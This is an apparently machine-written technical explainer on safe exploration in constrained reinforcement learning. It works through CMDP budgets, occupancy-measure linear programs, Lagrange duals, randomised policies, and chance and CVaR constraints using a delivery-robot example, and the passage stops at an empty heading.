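# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning under constraints on whole trajectories

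## What does it mean to explore safely under a limit on whole trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that scored well. Some attempts do damage, and safe exploration is the study of how to limit that damage while the agent is still learning. One large family of methods applies the limit to a whole run of behaviour rather than to each action.

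A robot that carries parcels through a busy office building may brush against chairs, walls and trolleys. An occasional touch does little harm, but a hundred in one trip will ruin the furniture and may hurt somebody. The owner wants fast deliveries and, say, no more than five touches per delivery. This instruction leaves open whether the limit already applies in the robot's first week, and whether five is an average over deliveries or a maximum for each one.

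### States, costs and trajectories

At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, which consists of its position, its speed and the readings of its distance sensors. It takes an action $a_t$, here a command to the wheels. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state. After every action, the environment returns a new state, a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The reward measures progress on the task, so the robot receives a small reward for getting closer to the addressee and a larger one for handing over the parcel. The cost measures harm and is never negative. Here it equals 1 if the robot touched something during that step and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

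An episode is one attempt from a start to a reset, which for the robot means one delivery of at most 1,000 steps. The trajectory, or rollout, is the full sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs in that one run. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions as a product:

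$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The agent controls only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. The building determines the others, and somebody there may step out of a doorway at the wrong moment. The same policy can therefore touch nothing on one delivery and eight things on the next, and any limit on trajectories has to account for this variation.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations discount this sum by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The value function $V_r^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. Replacing reward with cost in the same formula gives $V_c^\pi(s)$, the expected cost from $s$ onwards. Averaging each function over the possible starting states gives the policy's expected return $J_r(\pi)$ and expected cost $J_c(\pi)$.

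### Why exploration does harm

A robot that only repeated what had worked would never find the quicker corridor. It has to try actions with uncertain results, and the standard methods for doing so ignore danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action every so often, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were excellent. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, described most exploration methods as blind to risk, and Dario Amodei and colleagues made the same criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei and colleagues also warned that newer exploration strategies stick with one plan for a long stretch, which may do more harm than random actions if the plan is bad. For example, a delivery robot that spends a whole trip testing whether the canteen is a short cut at noon bumps many more chairs than one that occasionally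 moves at random.

Much of the danger comes early in training. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, point out that a new agent inevitably visits states about which it has little data, and that its value estimates are unreliable there. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace many violations during training to the agent underestimating $V_c^\pi$, so that risky regions look safe and the policy moves into them. They also report that existing algorithms for learning under constraints often break their limits badly during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning methods more widely.

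Two possible ways around this are to hard-code an escape and to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter that overrides its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. Hard-coding works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is roughly true of a helicopter near the ground but not of a power grid. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei acknowledged that most of reinforcement learning's successes came from training in simulators, but they expected simulators to fall short wherever people are part of the environment. This would include an office full of people, though simulation can still remove much of the robot's early clumsiness and leave it less to learn in the real office.

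### The constrained problem

The simplest way to make a robot careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward for every touch, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for any safety requirement during training, even if the final policy is careful.

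The alternative is to fix the outcome and let the algorithm find the trade-off. In its usual form this is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a Markov decision process with one or more costs and a limit on the expected sum of each. With a single cost and a trajectory budget $d$, the problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the average of $\sum_t\gamma^t c_t$ over the policy's trajectories, and $J_r(\pi)$ is the same average with rewards in place of costs. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among all policies whose average summed cost is at most $d$. For the delivery robot, $d=5$.

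The discount factor changes what the budget means. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that setting it to 1 for the cost gives an undiscounted budget, while a smaller value penalises later violations less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a touch at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Fourteen touches in a row from step 100 add up to about 4.8, so a robot that touches nothing in the corridor and then makes those fourteen touches in the addressee's office stays within a budget of five. Ray and colleagues avoid this by summing undiscounted costs over episodes of finite length. Mani and colleagues discount the costs, as do Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Budgets from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the number is the same.

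The framework is older than its use for safety. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, and asked how to minimise one cost while keeping the others under fixed bounds. This is a planning problem, in which the designer computes a good policy from known transition probabilities, without risking damage by trying out actions. Research on risk in learning agents developed separately during the 1990s and 2000s, and García and Fernández surveyed it in 2015, with constraints as one approach among several. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then included safe exploration in a short list of research problems in AI safety generally, and called it arguably the most studied of them.

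In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They acknowledged that a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) defines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best, but doesn't specify how to explore acceptably while searching for the best one.

One older alternative to their proposal treats an agent as safe if it can always undo its mistakes by returning to where it was. Ray and colleagues object that this forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Handing over a parcel, for example, is irreversible. A more serious criticism is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If the designers forget to count contact with people's ankles, the robot can bruise them and still stay within its budget, so the difficulty of specifying what people want has only moved from the reward to the cost.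 Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but reply that they can be learned from human data just as rewards can. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" will carry over from one task to another better than a reward does. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

### When the limit must hold

The CMDP's objective and constraint apply to one policy, but learning produces a long series of them, $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{\text{last}}$, and the agent acts in the world with each. Mani and colleagues point out that the usual objective is to maximise $J_r(\pi_{\text{last}})$ subject to $J_c(\pi_{\text{last}})\le d$, while the damage done during learning is proportional to $\sum_i J_c(\pi_i)$, which the objective does not include. A robot could damage the office for a month while learning, and its final policy would still count as a perfect solution if it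 made four touches per delivery.

The literature has often been vague about whether safety constraints must hold during learning. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which allows a method to qualify by respecting them only at deployment. Work on safe exploration tends to be stricter. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes the initial learning period in its definition. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general as the requirement that every intermediate policy be safe, as well as the last one.

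Some approaches compromise between these two extremes. Mani and colleagues try to keep the total training cost low without promising that any given policy meets the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* calls for a guaranteed bound on violations during training. Ray and colleagues measure the average cost per step over the whole training run, and note that if this average multiplied by the typical episode length is at most $d$, the average training episode met the limit. Suppose the delivery robot trains for 1,000 deliveries, with 50 touches in each of the first 100 and none afterwards. It averages exactly five touches per delivery, which meets the limit, even though each of the first 100 deliveries had ten times the allowed number. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that a long run can average away bad behaviour at its start and a wildly oscillating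 run can score the same as a steady one.

Wendl and colleagues take the strict position and write it into the problem. If $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent uses in episode $n$, they require

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every } n=1,\dots,N$$

and measure the reward lost in the meantime separately, as regret. Poor performance during learning is tolerable in this formulation and a breach of the budget is not. The price shows up at $n=1$. An agent with no knowledge of its surroundings has no grounds for believing that its first policy meets any limit, so something has to come from outside. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious backup policy, obtained for instance from earlier data or a simulator, that already satisfies the constraint. For the robot this might be a slow crawl along the middle of the corridor.

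### What must stay under the limit

Even after the timing is settled, "at most five touches" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some limit each time step separately, which is different from setting a budget for the whole trajectory. When the limit covers the whole trajectory, the main choice is whether it applies to the average cost, the probability of a bad trajectory, or every trajectory. Three imaginary robots show how much these options differ.

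| Touches per delivery | Average of at most 5 | At most 1% of deliveries above 5 | Every delivery at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | met | met | met |
| 0 on 95 deliveries in 100, 100 on the other five | met (average 5) | broken (5%) | broken |
| 5 on 99 deliveries in 100, 200 on the other one | broken (average 6.95) | met (1%) | broken |

The first column is the CMDP constraint, which rates the first two robots as equally safe, though few owners would agree. Wachi and colleagues say the constraint is popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so methods built for one carry over to the other, and because its theory is well studied. The expected sum of costs depends only on how often the policy visits each combination of state and action (its occupancy measure). Liu and colleagues call such a limit a soft constraint, since the agent can recover from a bad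 move as long as the total stays below the threshold. This suits harms that add up, like scuffs on furniture, but is much less suited to a fall down the stairs, unless the designers give the fall a far higher cost than a touch.

The second column is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a trajectory exceeds its budget. The second robot violates it but the third satisfies it, because the constraint depends on how often deliveries exceed the budget, not by how much. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst trajectories, also reflects the size of the costs. Over the worst 1% of deliveries, it is 5 for the first robot, 100 for the second and 200 for the third. The last column is an almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability one. It is the closest to what most people would understand by a limit, and the hardest to satisfy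 in a building where people move about.

Wendl and colleagues prove that their method satisfies its constraint in every training episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number that the designers choose. The constraint, $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$, limits an average, and $\delta$ covers the possibility that what the agent assumes or has learned about its environment is wrong. The guarantee is therefore not a chance constraint on trajectories. Even when the constraint is satisfied, a single delivery may end with more than five touches.

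## Why does a limit on occupancy differ from a limit on every step?

The average cost of a policy depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure is the table of these frequencies. With it, standard optimisation software can solve the constrained problem exactly, at least in small environments. The table also makes it easy to see how a trajectory budget differs from a per-step limit.

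### From visits to costs

For episodes of fixed length, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, define the occupancy measure as the expected number of visits to each state-action pair at each time step. The robot is in exactly one state at a time, so this number is a probability:

$$q_t(s,a)=\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

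Suppose the robot is at the canteen door at step 40 in three deliveries out of ten, and half of those times it turns in. The entry for that step, state and action is then 0.15.

To get the expected cost of a policy, multiply each entry by $c(s,a)$, the average cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and add everything up:

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}q_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proves in three lines that a policy's expected cost is linear in $q$. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each step, and each of those is a sum of costs weighted by their probabilities, which are the entries of $q$. If one policy costs 2 on average and another costs 6, a policy whose visit probabilities are halfway between theirs costs 4 on average. Expected reward is also linear in $q$.

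Not every table of probabilities is an occupancy measure, because the robot can't appear in a room without having come from somewhere. The flow equations express this:

$$\sum_a q_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q_{t-1}(s',a')$$

The left side is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, and the right side is the probability of arriving there from wherever the robot was one step earlier. Suppose that at step 6 the robot is at the lift in half of its deliveries and in the kitchen in the other half. If it moves to the hall with probability 0.8 from the lift and 0.2 from the kitchen, the probability that it is in the hall at step 7 must be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. At the first step, the entries for each state must add up to $\mu(s)$, the probability of starting there.

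With discounting, one table covers all time steps. Its entries are $q(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi)$, and the flow equations become

$$\sum_a q(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a')$$

Some works, including *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024), multiply the table by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to one. The budget then needs the same scaling, so a budget of five becomes 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$.

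The flow equations also work in the other direction. Any non-negative table that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing each entry by the total for its state gives that policy:

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_b q_t(s,b)}$$

If the total is zero, the robot never reaches that state at that step, so any action will do. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, the set of all occupancy measures is a convex polytope because the equations are linear. A polytope is a solid with flat faces, and convexity means that the average of any two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) proves the corresponding averaging property for continuous states.

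### The linear program

The constrained problem now has a linear objective, a linear budget and linear flow equations, so it is a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a}q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a}q_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d\\
& \sum_a q_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q_{t-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } t\ge 1\\
& \sum_a q_0(s,a)=\mu(s)
\end{aligned}$$

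*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that policy optimisation is not convex in the policy's parameters but becomes linear in occupancies, and that each budget adds one inequality.

Solving the program requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent lacks at the start. The program also has one unknown for every combination of step, state and action. A robot with 10,000 possible positions, four commands and 1,000 steps has 40 million unknowns, and one that steers by camera images has far too many states to list. Efroni and colleagues expect the computation needed to solve such programs to become prohibitive as the number of states grows. The program is still worth studying because it shows what the best policy under a budget looks like.

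### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose the robot can take either of two routes. The shortcut has four steps that cost 1 each, and it earns a total reward of 10. The detour costs nothing and earns a total reward of 6. The expected total cost can be at most 1.

Let $x$ be the occupancy of the choice "shortcut" at the start. By the flow equations, the detour has occupancy $1-x$, and each of the four steps along the shortcut has occupancy $x$. The whole program shrinks to

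$$\max_{0\le x\le 1}\;10x+6(1-x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 4x\le 1$$

The solution is $x=1/4$. The best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average.

With a limit of 1 on the cost of each step, by contrast, the robot takes the shortcut on every delivery, because no step costs more than 1, and incurs a total cost of 4 each time. Any lower limit forbids the shortcut altogether.

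| Rule | How often the robot takes the shortcut | Average reward | Average cost | Cost of a single delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | a quarter of the time | 7 | 1 | 0 or 4 |
| Cost of each step at most 1 | always | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of each step below 1 | never | 6 | 0 | 0 |

No per-step limit produces the first row. But no delivery in that row costs 1. Three out of four cost nothing, and the other costs four times the budget. Limiting such costly trajectories, the subject of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), requires information that the occupancy measure doesn't contain.

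### The price of the budget

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint. The variable $\lambda$ that belongs to the budget works as a price per unit of cost. For a given price, the agent solves an ordinary problem without constraints, in which each step earns $r-\lambda c$. The dual then looks for the price at which the best achievable value is lowest:

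$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]$$

In the example, the shortcut is worth $10-4\lambda$ after subtracting the penalty, and the detour is worth 6. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot prefers the shortcut and the bracket is $10-3\lambda$. Above 1, it prefers the detour and the bracket is $6+\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=1$, where the value is 7, the same as in the original program. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the program and its dual have the same value under appropriate conditions, including for some problems with infinitely many states.

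The Lagrange multiplier also measures how much reward the robot gains per unit of extra safety budget. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 lets the robot take the shortcut half the time, which increases its expected reward from 7 to 8. Once the budget reaches 4, the robot can always take the shortcut, and a larger budget adds no reward. A very high multiplier means that a slightly larger budget would add a lot of reward, which may be a reason for the owner to reconsider the budget or clear some chairs out of the corridor.

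A known safe policy gives an upper bound on the price. Efroni and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly below the budget, which optimisation theory calls a Slater point, and they use the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{reward lost by using the safe policy instead of the best one}}{\text{budget that the safe policy leaves unspent}}$$

The Lagrange multiplier cannot be higher than $\rho$. If it were, the safe policy's reward plus the multiplier times its unused budget would exceed the optimum, which contradicts the equality of the program's optimal value and its dual's. The detour loses 1 unit of reward and leaves 1 unit of budget, so the bound is 1 and exact. If the safest available policy barely meets the budget, the bound can be very large, and the reward guarantees that Efroni and colleagues prove for their multiplier-based algorithms get weaker.

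This also shows the problem with fixed penalties. With a penalty of 0.9 per unit of cost, the shortcut is worth 6.4, so the robot always takes it and incurs four times the budgeted cost. With a penalty of 1.1, the shortcut is worth 5.6, and the robot never takes it. At exactly 1 the two routes are tied, and the penalised reward gives the robot no reason to choose the shortcut a quarter of the time. Even a designer who guesses this penalty still needs the budget to determine how often the robot should take each route.

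### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy without randomness. The agent can find it by working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state. Efroni and colleagues note that this procedure can fail under a budget. Whether the robot should squeeze past the trolleys depends on how much cost it expects to incur elsewhere in the building and during deliveries where it meets no trolleys.

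With one budget, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. Some optimal solution of a linear program always lies at a corner of the feasible region. Without a budget, every corner of the occupancy polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy. The budget adds new corners where it cuts an edge, and each is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of that edge. In the example, the polytope is a line segment from "always detour" to "always shortcut", and the budget cuts it a quarter of the way along.

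Jiang and Ye find that an optimal corner has one non-zero entry for each flow equation plus one for each budget that the policy uses in full. Every state that the robot visits needs at least one non-zero entry, because the robot must take some action there. With a single budget, the policy therefore has to randomise in at most one state. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove a related result for processes that are certain to end and may have infinitely many states. If $m$ numbers describe a policy's performance, such as its reward and costs, then a mixture of $m+1$ deterministic policies can match any policy's numbers exactly.

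In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), the agent draws one policy from the mixture before it starts and follows it throughout the run. It could instead draw afresh in each state. Both methods can have the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected cost, but their trajectories can be very different. For example, a robot might pass four crowded doorways per delivery. Hurrying through a doorway saves time but has a cost of 1. If the robot decides once per delivery, with probability 1/4, to hurry through all four, a quarter of its deliveries cost 4. If it decides separately at each doorway, with the same probability, only about one delivery in 256 costs 4. The average cost is 1 in both cases, and the two methods are equivalent in the linear program.

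Drawing a routine only once is more worrying for a system that never resets. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) solves a scheduling problem with limits on long-run averages, where an optimal policy picks a fixed routine at random at the first step and follows it forever. If the routines use different amounts of a limited resource, the limit holds on average over the random choice, but an installation that draws a more demanding routine may exceed it permanently.

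The best policy also tends to use its whole budget. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that is optimal without the budget exceeds it, then every optimal policy under the budget has a cost of exactly $d$. If an optimal policy left some budget unused, mixing in a small amount of a policy that ignores the budget and has a higher reward would raise the reward while keeping the cost below $d$, because both are linear in occupancy. The original policy would therefore not be optimal. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, and Fan and colleagues caution that it applies to a neural network only if the network can represent an optimal policy.

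The optimal policy has no safety margin, so even a slight underestimate of the cost can put it over the limit. A designer who wants a margin has to build it into the constraint, for instance by setting the budget at four touches when five are acceptable.

### Half-space and box

We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected costs at each step, $x_t=\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t]$. A trajectory budget $\sum_t x_t\le d$ allows every point on one side of a flat surface, a region called a half-space. Fixed per-step limits $x_t\le b_t$ allow the points in a box with sides $b_t$.

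With two steps and a budget of 1, the allowed points form a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so the policy may use the whole budget at either step. Fixed limits on each step form a box instead, and no box matches the triangle. A box that contains both (1,0) and (0,1) also contains (1,1), which has a total cost of 2. A box that fits inside the triangle must have sides that add up to no more than 1, so it leaves out at least one of (1,0) and (0,1).

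The mismatch grows with the length of the trajectory. A per-step limit that allows a touch at any one of 1,000 steps allows a touch at all of them, although the owner meant to allow only five. If the per-step limits are instead strict enough to keep the total within the budget, the largest box they can form has sides of $d/T$ for $T$ steps. This box fills half of the triangle when $T=2$, about 9% of the corresponding solid when $T=4$, and less than 0.04% when $T=10$. Volume is only a rough measure of how much freedom the fixed limits remove, since the environment rules out many of these points anyway.

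Per-step limits don't have to reduce reward. If the best policy under the budget has expected costs $x_0^*,x_1^*,\dots$, then per-step limits set to exactly those values allow that policy and allow nothing over budget. But the designer must solve the budgeted problem first to find those values. Fixed limits therefore reduce reward mainly when nobody knows in advance where in the trajectory the risk is worth taking, as is usual while an agent is still learning.

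A limit on the expected cost at each step also differs from a limit on the cost of each step the robot actually takes. In the shortcut example, the expected costs are $(x,x,x,x)$, so limiting each to 1/4 gives the same policy as the budget of 1. The per-step limits in the table above apply to the step actually taken, so any limit below 1 forbids the shortcut. Tossing a coin at the start lowers the expected cost of step 3, but it doesn't lower the cost of that step for a robot already on the shortcut.

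A budget on the expected total cost of a trajectory lets lower cost at one step offset higher cost at another, and lower cost in one trajectory offset higher cost in another. Limits on the expected cost at each step prevent offsetting between steps but still allow it between trajectories. Limits on the cost of each action prevent both. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the mean cost of each action the agent takes, and notes that lower cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another.

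The right choice depends on the harm. A budget suits scuffs on furniture, while preventing a fall down the stairs calls for a filter that blocks the single dangerous action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by recalculating the per-step limit during the trajectory, using the remaining budget and the number of steps left.

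### Limits on particular states and other convex constraints

A cost function adds up harm from all over the building, but an owner may care about particular places. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put limits directly on the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which they call its density $\rho(s)$:

$$\rho_{\min}(s)\le\rho(s)\le\rho_{\max}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

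Their main example is a fleet of electric vehicles in Manhattan. The vehicles must reach their destinations without running low on energy, and each charging station can hold a limited number of them. An upper limit on density at each station expresses this capacity limit directly.

The method adjusts the reward separately for each limit. If the fleet uses a station too much, the method increases the penalty it subtracts from the reward for visiting that station. If a state has a minimum and the fleet visits it too rarely, the method adds a bonus for visiting. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the adjusted rewards, and the method then measures the new densities. This loop repeats until every limit holds and only the limits that bind still change the reward. Qin and colleagues prove that this gets close to an optimal solution even if the learning algorithm is imperfect.

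They argue that density limits save designers the work of inventing and tuning cost functions. This is convincing for charging stations, where the limit is a physical quantity, but less so for a robot in an office, because somebody would still have to decide how many visits to the canteen are too many. An ordinary CMDP can already limit visits to a single state with a cost function that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the advantage of density limits is that they handle many states at once. In a continuous space, the CMDP would need infinitely many such cost functions.

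Qin and colleagues also describe the usual trajectory budget as a special case of a density constraint. A budget is a linear limit on densities, provided the cost depends only on the state. But separate limits for each state form a box in the space of densities, while a budget forms a half-space, so per-state limits differ from a budget in the same way that per-step limits do. Per-state limits do not let the fleet make up for crowding one station by avoiding another.

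*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) allows a much wider range of constraint shapes. At each step the agent observes several measurements, such as the distance it travelled, whether it hit a rock and which square it is on. The designer chooses a convex target set, such as a half-space, a box or a ball, and the task is to find a mixture of policies for which the expected discounted totals of these measurements lie inside it.

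The method treats the search as a game between two players. The first player sets a weight for each measurement, and the weights combine the measurements into a single reward. The second player is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which looks for a good policy under that reward. The first player then adjusts the weights to penalise whatever takes the policy's average measurements outside the target. After $T$ rounds, the output is an equal mixture of all $T$ policies. Its distance from the target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from errors made by the learning algorithm and in the estimates of the averages. Halving the part of the distance that shrinks takes four times as many rounds. Each round may involve training a policy, although the method saves time by reusing earlier ones.

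Miryoosefi and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and a random action replaces the chosen one 5% of the time. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2. Their method met this limit after about 8,000 steps and earned about as much reward as an existing method that adjusts a penalty for violating the constraint. They then added a diversity constraint, which required the distribution of the rover's visits to be within a distance of 0.12 of an even spread over one half of the grid. The distributions that meet this requirement form a ball, and the existing method could not enforce it.

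The experiment shows that the idea works, but it allowed a one in five chance of a crash, which is too high for a real rover mission. The constraint also applies to the mixture of policies as a whole. The rover follows only one of these policies in each episode, and that policy may hit rocks more often than the limit allows. The method does not limit crashes while it is still searching.

### When trajectories start somewhere else

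The starting probabilities $\mu(s)$ appear in the flow equations, and under a budget they can affect which policy is optimal. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this fails for CMDPs. A policy that is optimal for one set of starting probabilities may perform poorly for another, or may exceed the budget.

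In the shortcut example, suppose the robot starts a quarter of its deliveries from the post room and the rest from the front desk, and only the post room has access to the shortcut. The robot can then take the shortcut every time it starts from the post room, because the average cost over all deliveries is still 4 × 1/4 = 1. If the front desk closes and every delivery starts from the post room, the same policy in the same corridor has an average cost of 4 per delivery. A limit on the cost of each action would forbid the same actions wherever the trajectory began.

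Solving the program again for every change can take a long time, so Tercan and Ozay look for quick upper bounds on the best reward under the new starting probabilities. The simplest bound uses the dual program. Starting probabilities appear only in the objective of the dual and not in its constraints, so an old dual solution is still valid after they change. With one budget, the bound is

$$V^*(\mu_{\text{new}})\le\sum_s\mu_{\text{new}}(s)\,W(s)+\lambda d$$

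where $V^*$ is the best reward achievable within the budget, and $W(s)$ and $\lambda$ are the old dual values of each starting state and of the budget. Comparing the bound with what the old policy earns shows how much reward a new solution could add at most.

They compared the dual bound with two others. One treats the change as a disturbance to the linear program, and the other uses the fact that the best reward is a concave function of the starting probabilities. On 100 random CMDPs with 100 states each, the dual bound was typically within 0.3% of the true value even for the largest changes, compared with about 9% for the disturbance bound and 61% for the concavity bound. The concavity bound also requires solving a separate program for every state. However, the dual bound gives no lower limit on the best reward.

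In one of the paper's examples, a controller has to balance a pendulum upright with its pivot at the surface of a body of water. One budget limits the time the pendulum spends under water, and another limits the energy the controller uses. Tercan and Ozay computed the best policy for pendulums that usually start near the top. Balancing from there takes very little force, so the policy can waste energy in positions it rarely reaches and still stay within budget. Under most other starting conditions, it exceeded its energy budget. They then drew 100 random sets of starting probabilities and counted how often each policy stayed within both budgets and within 0.01 of the best reward. The policy for starts near the top did so in 33% of cases, and a policy for evenly spread starts did so in 51%. A policy for starts near the bottom did so in only 1%, largely because it used too little force and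 lost reward.

A controller could avoid the problem by recording its starting state and following a plan made for that state. For the pendulum, which Tercan and Ozay divide into 2,500 states, that would mean solving for 2,500 separate plans.

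## How can the probability of a very costly trajectory be bounded?

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 10 on 95 deliveries out of 100 and a cost of 200 on the other five. The average is 19.5, which meets an expected budget of 25, even though five deliveries each cost eight times the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* shows that trained policies can behave the same way, using a budget of 25 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks. On one navigation task, policies from constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method for expected budgets, had an average cost of 19, but the worst 10% of their episodes averaged 139. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the CPO result is the only clear case of policies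 meeting the expected budget while their worst episodes far exceeded it.

### Two limits on the tail

Let $C=\sum_t c_t$ be the total cost of a trajectory. A chance constraint limits how often this total exceeds the budget:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$$

In the example, 5% of deliveries cost more than 25. The robot therefore meets the constraint with $\delta=0.05$ and breaks it with $\delta=0.01$.

A chance constraint can also cover places instead of totals. Wachi and colleagues describe a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state:

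$$\Pr(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$$

Suppose the owner declares the canteen off limits. The robot enters it on the five costly deliveries and on three others, when the canteen is empty. The probability of entering is then 8%, however long each visit lasts.

For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big)$$

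The worst ten deliveries in the example are five that cost 200 and five that cost 10, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ should be 105. The formula gives this value at $\eta=10$. Five percent of deliveries exceed 10 by 190, so the average excess over all deliveries is 9.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 95, and adding $\eta$ gives 105. The minimising $\eta$, called the value at risk, is a cost that separates the worst fraction from the rest. For any fixed $\eta$ the expression is an ordinary expectation, which makes it convenient for learning algorithms.

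A limit on CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint with the same numbers. If more than 5% of trajectories cost over 25, then all of the worst 5% do, so their average cost is also over 25. Keeping $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ at or below 25 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of trajectories exceed 25. The reverse does not hold, since the robot in the example meets the 5% chance constraint but has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of 200.

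### Three ways to toss a coin

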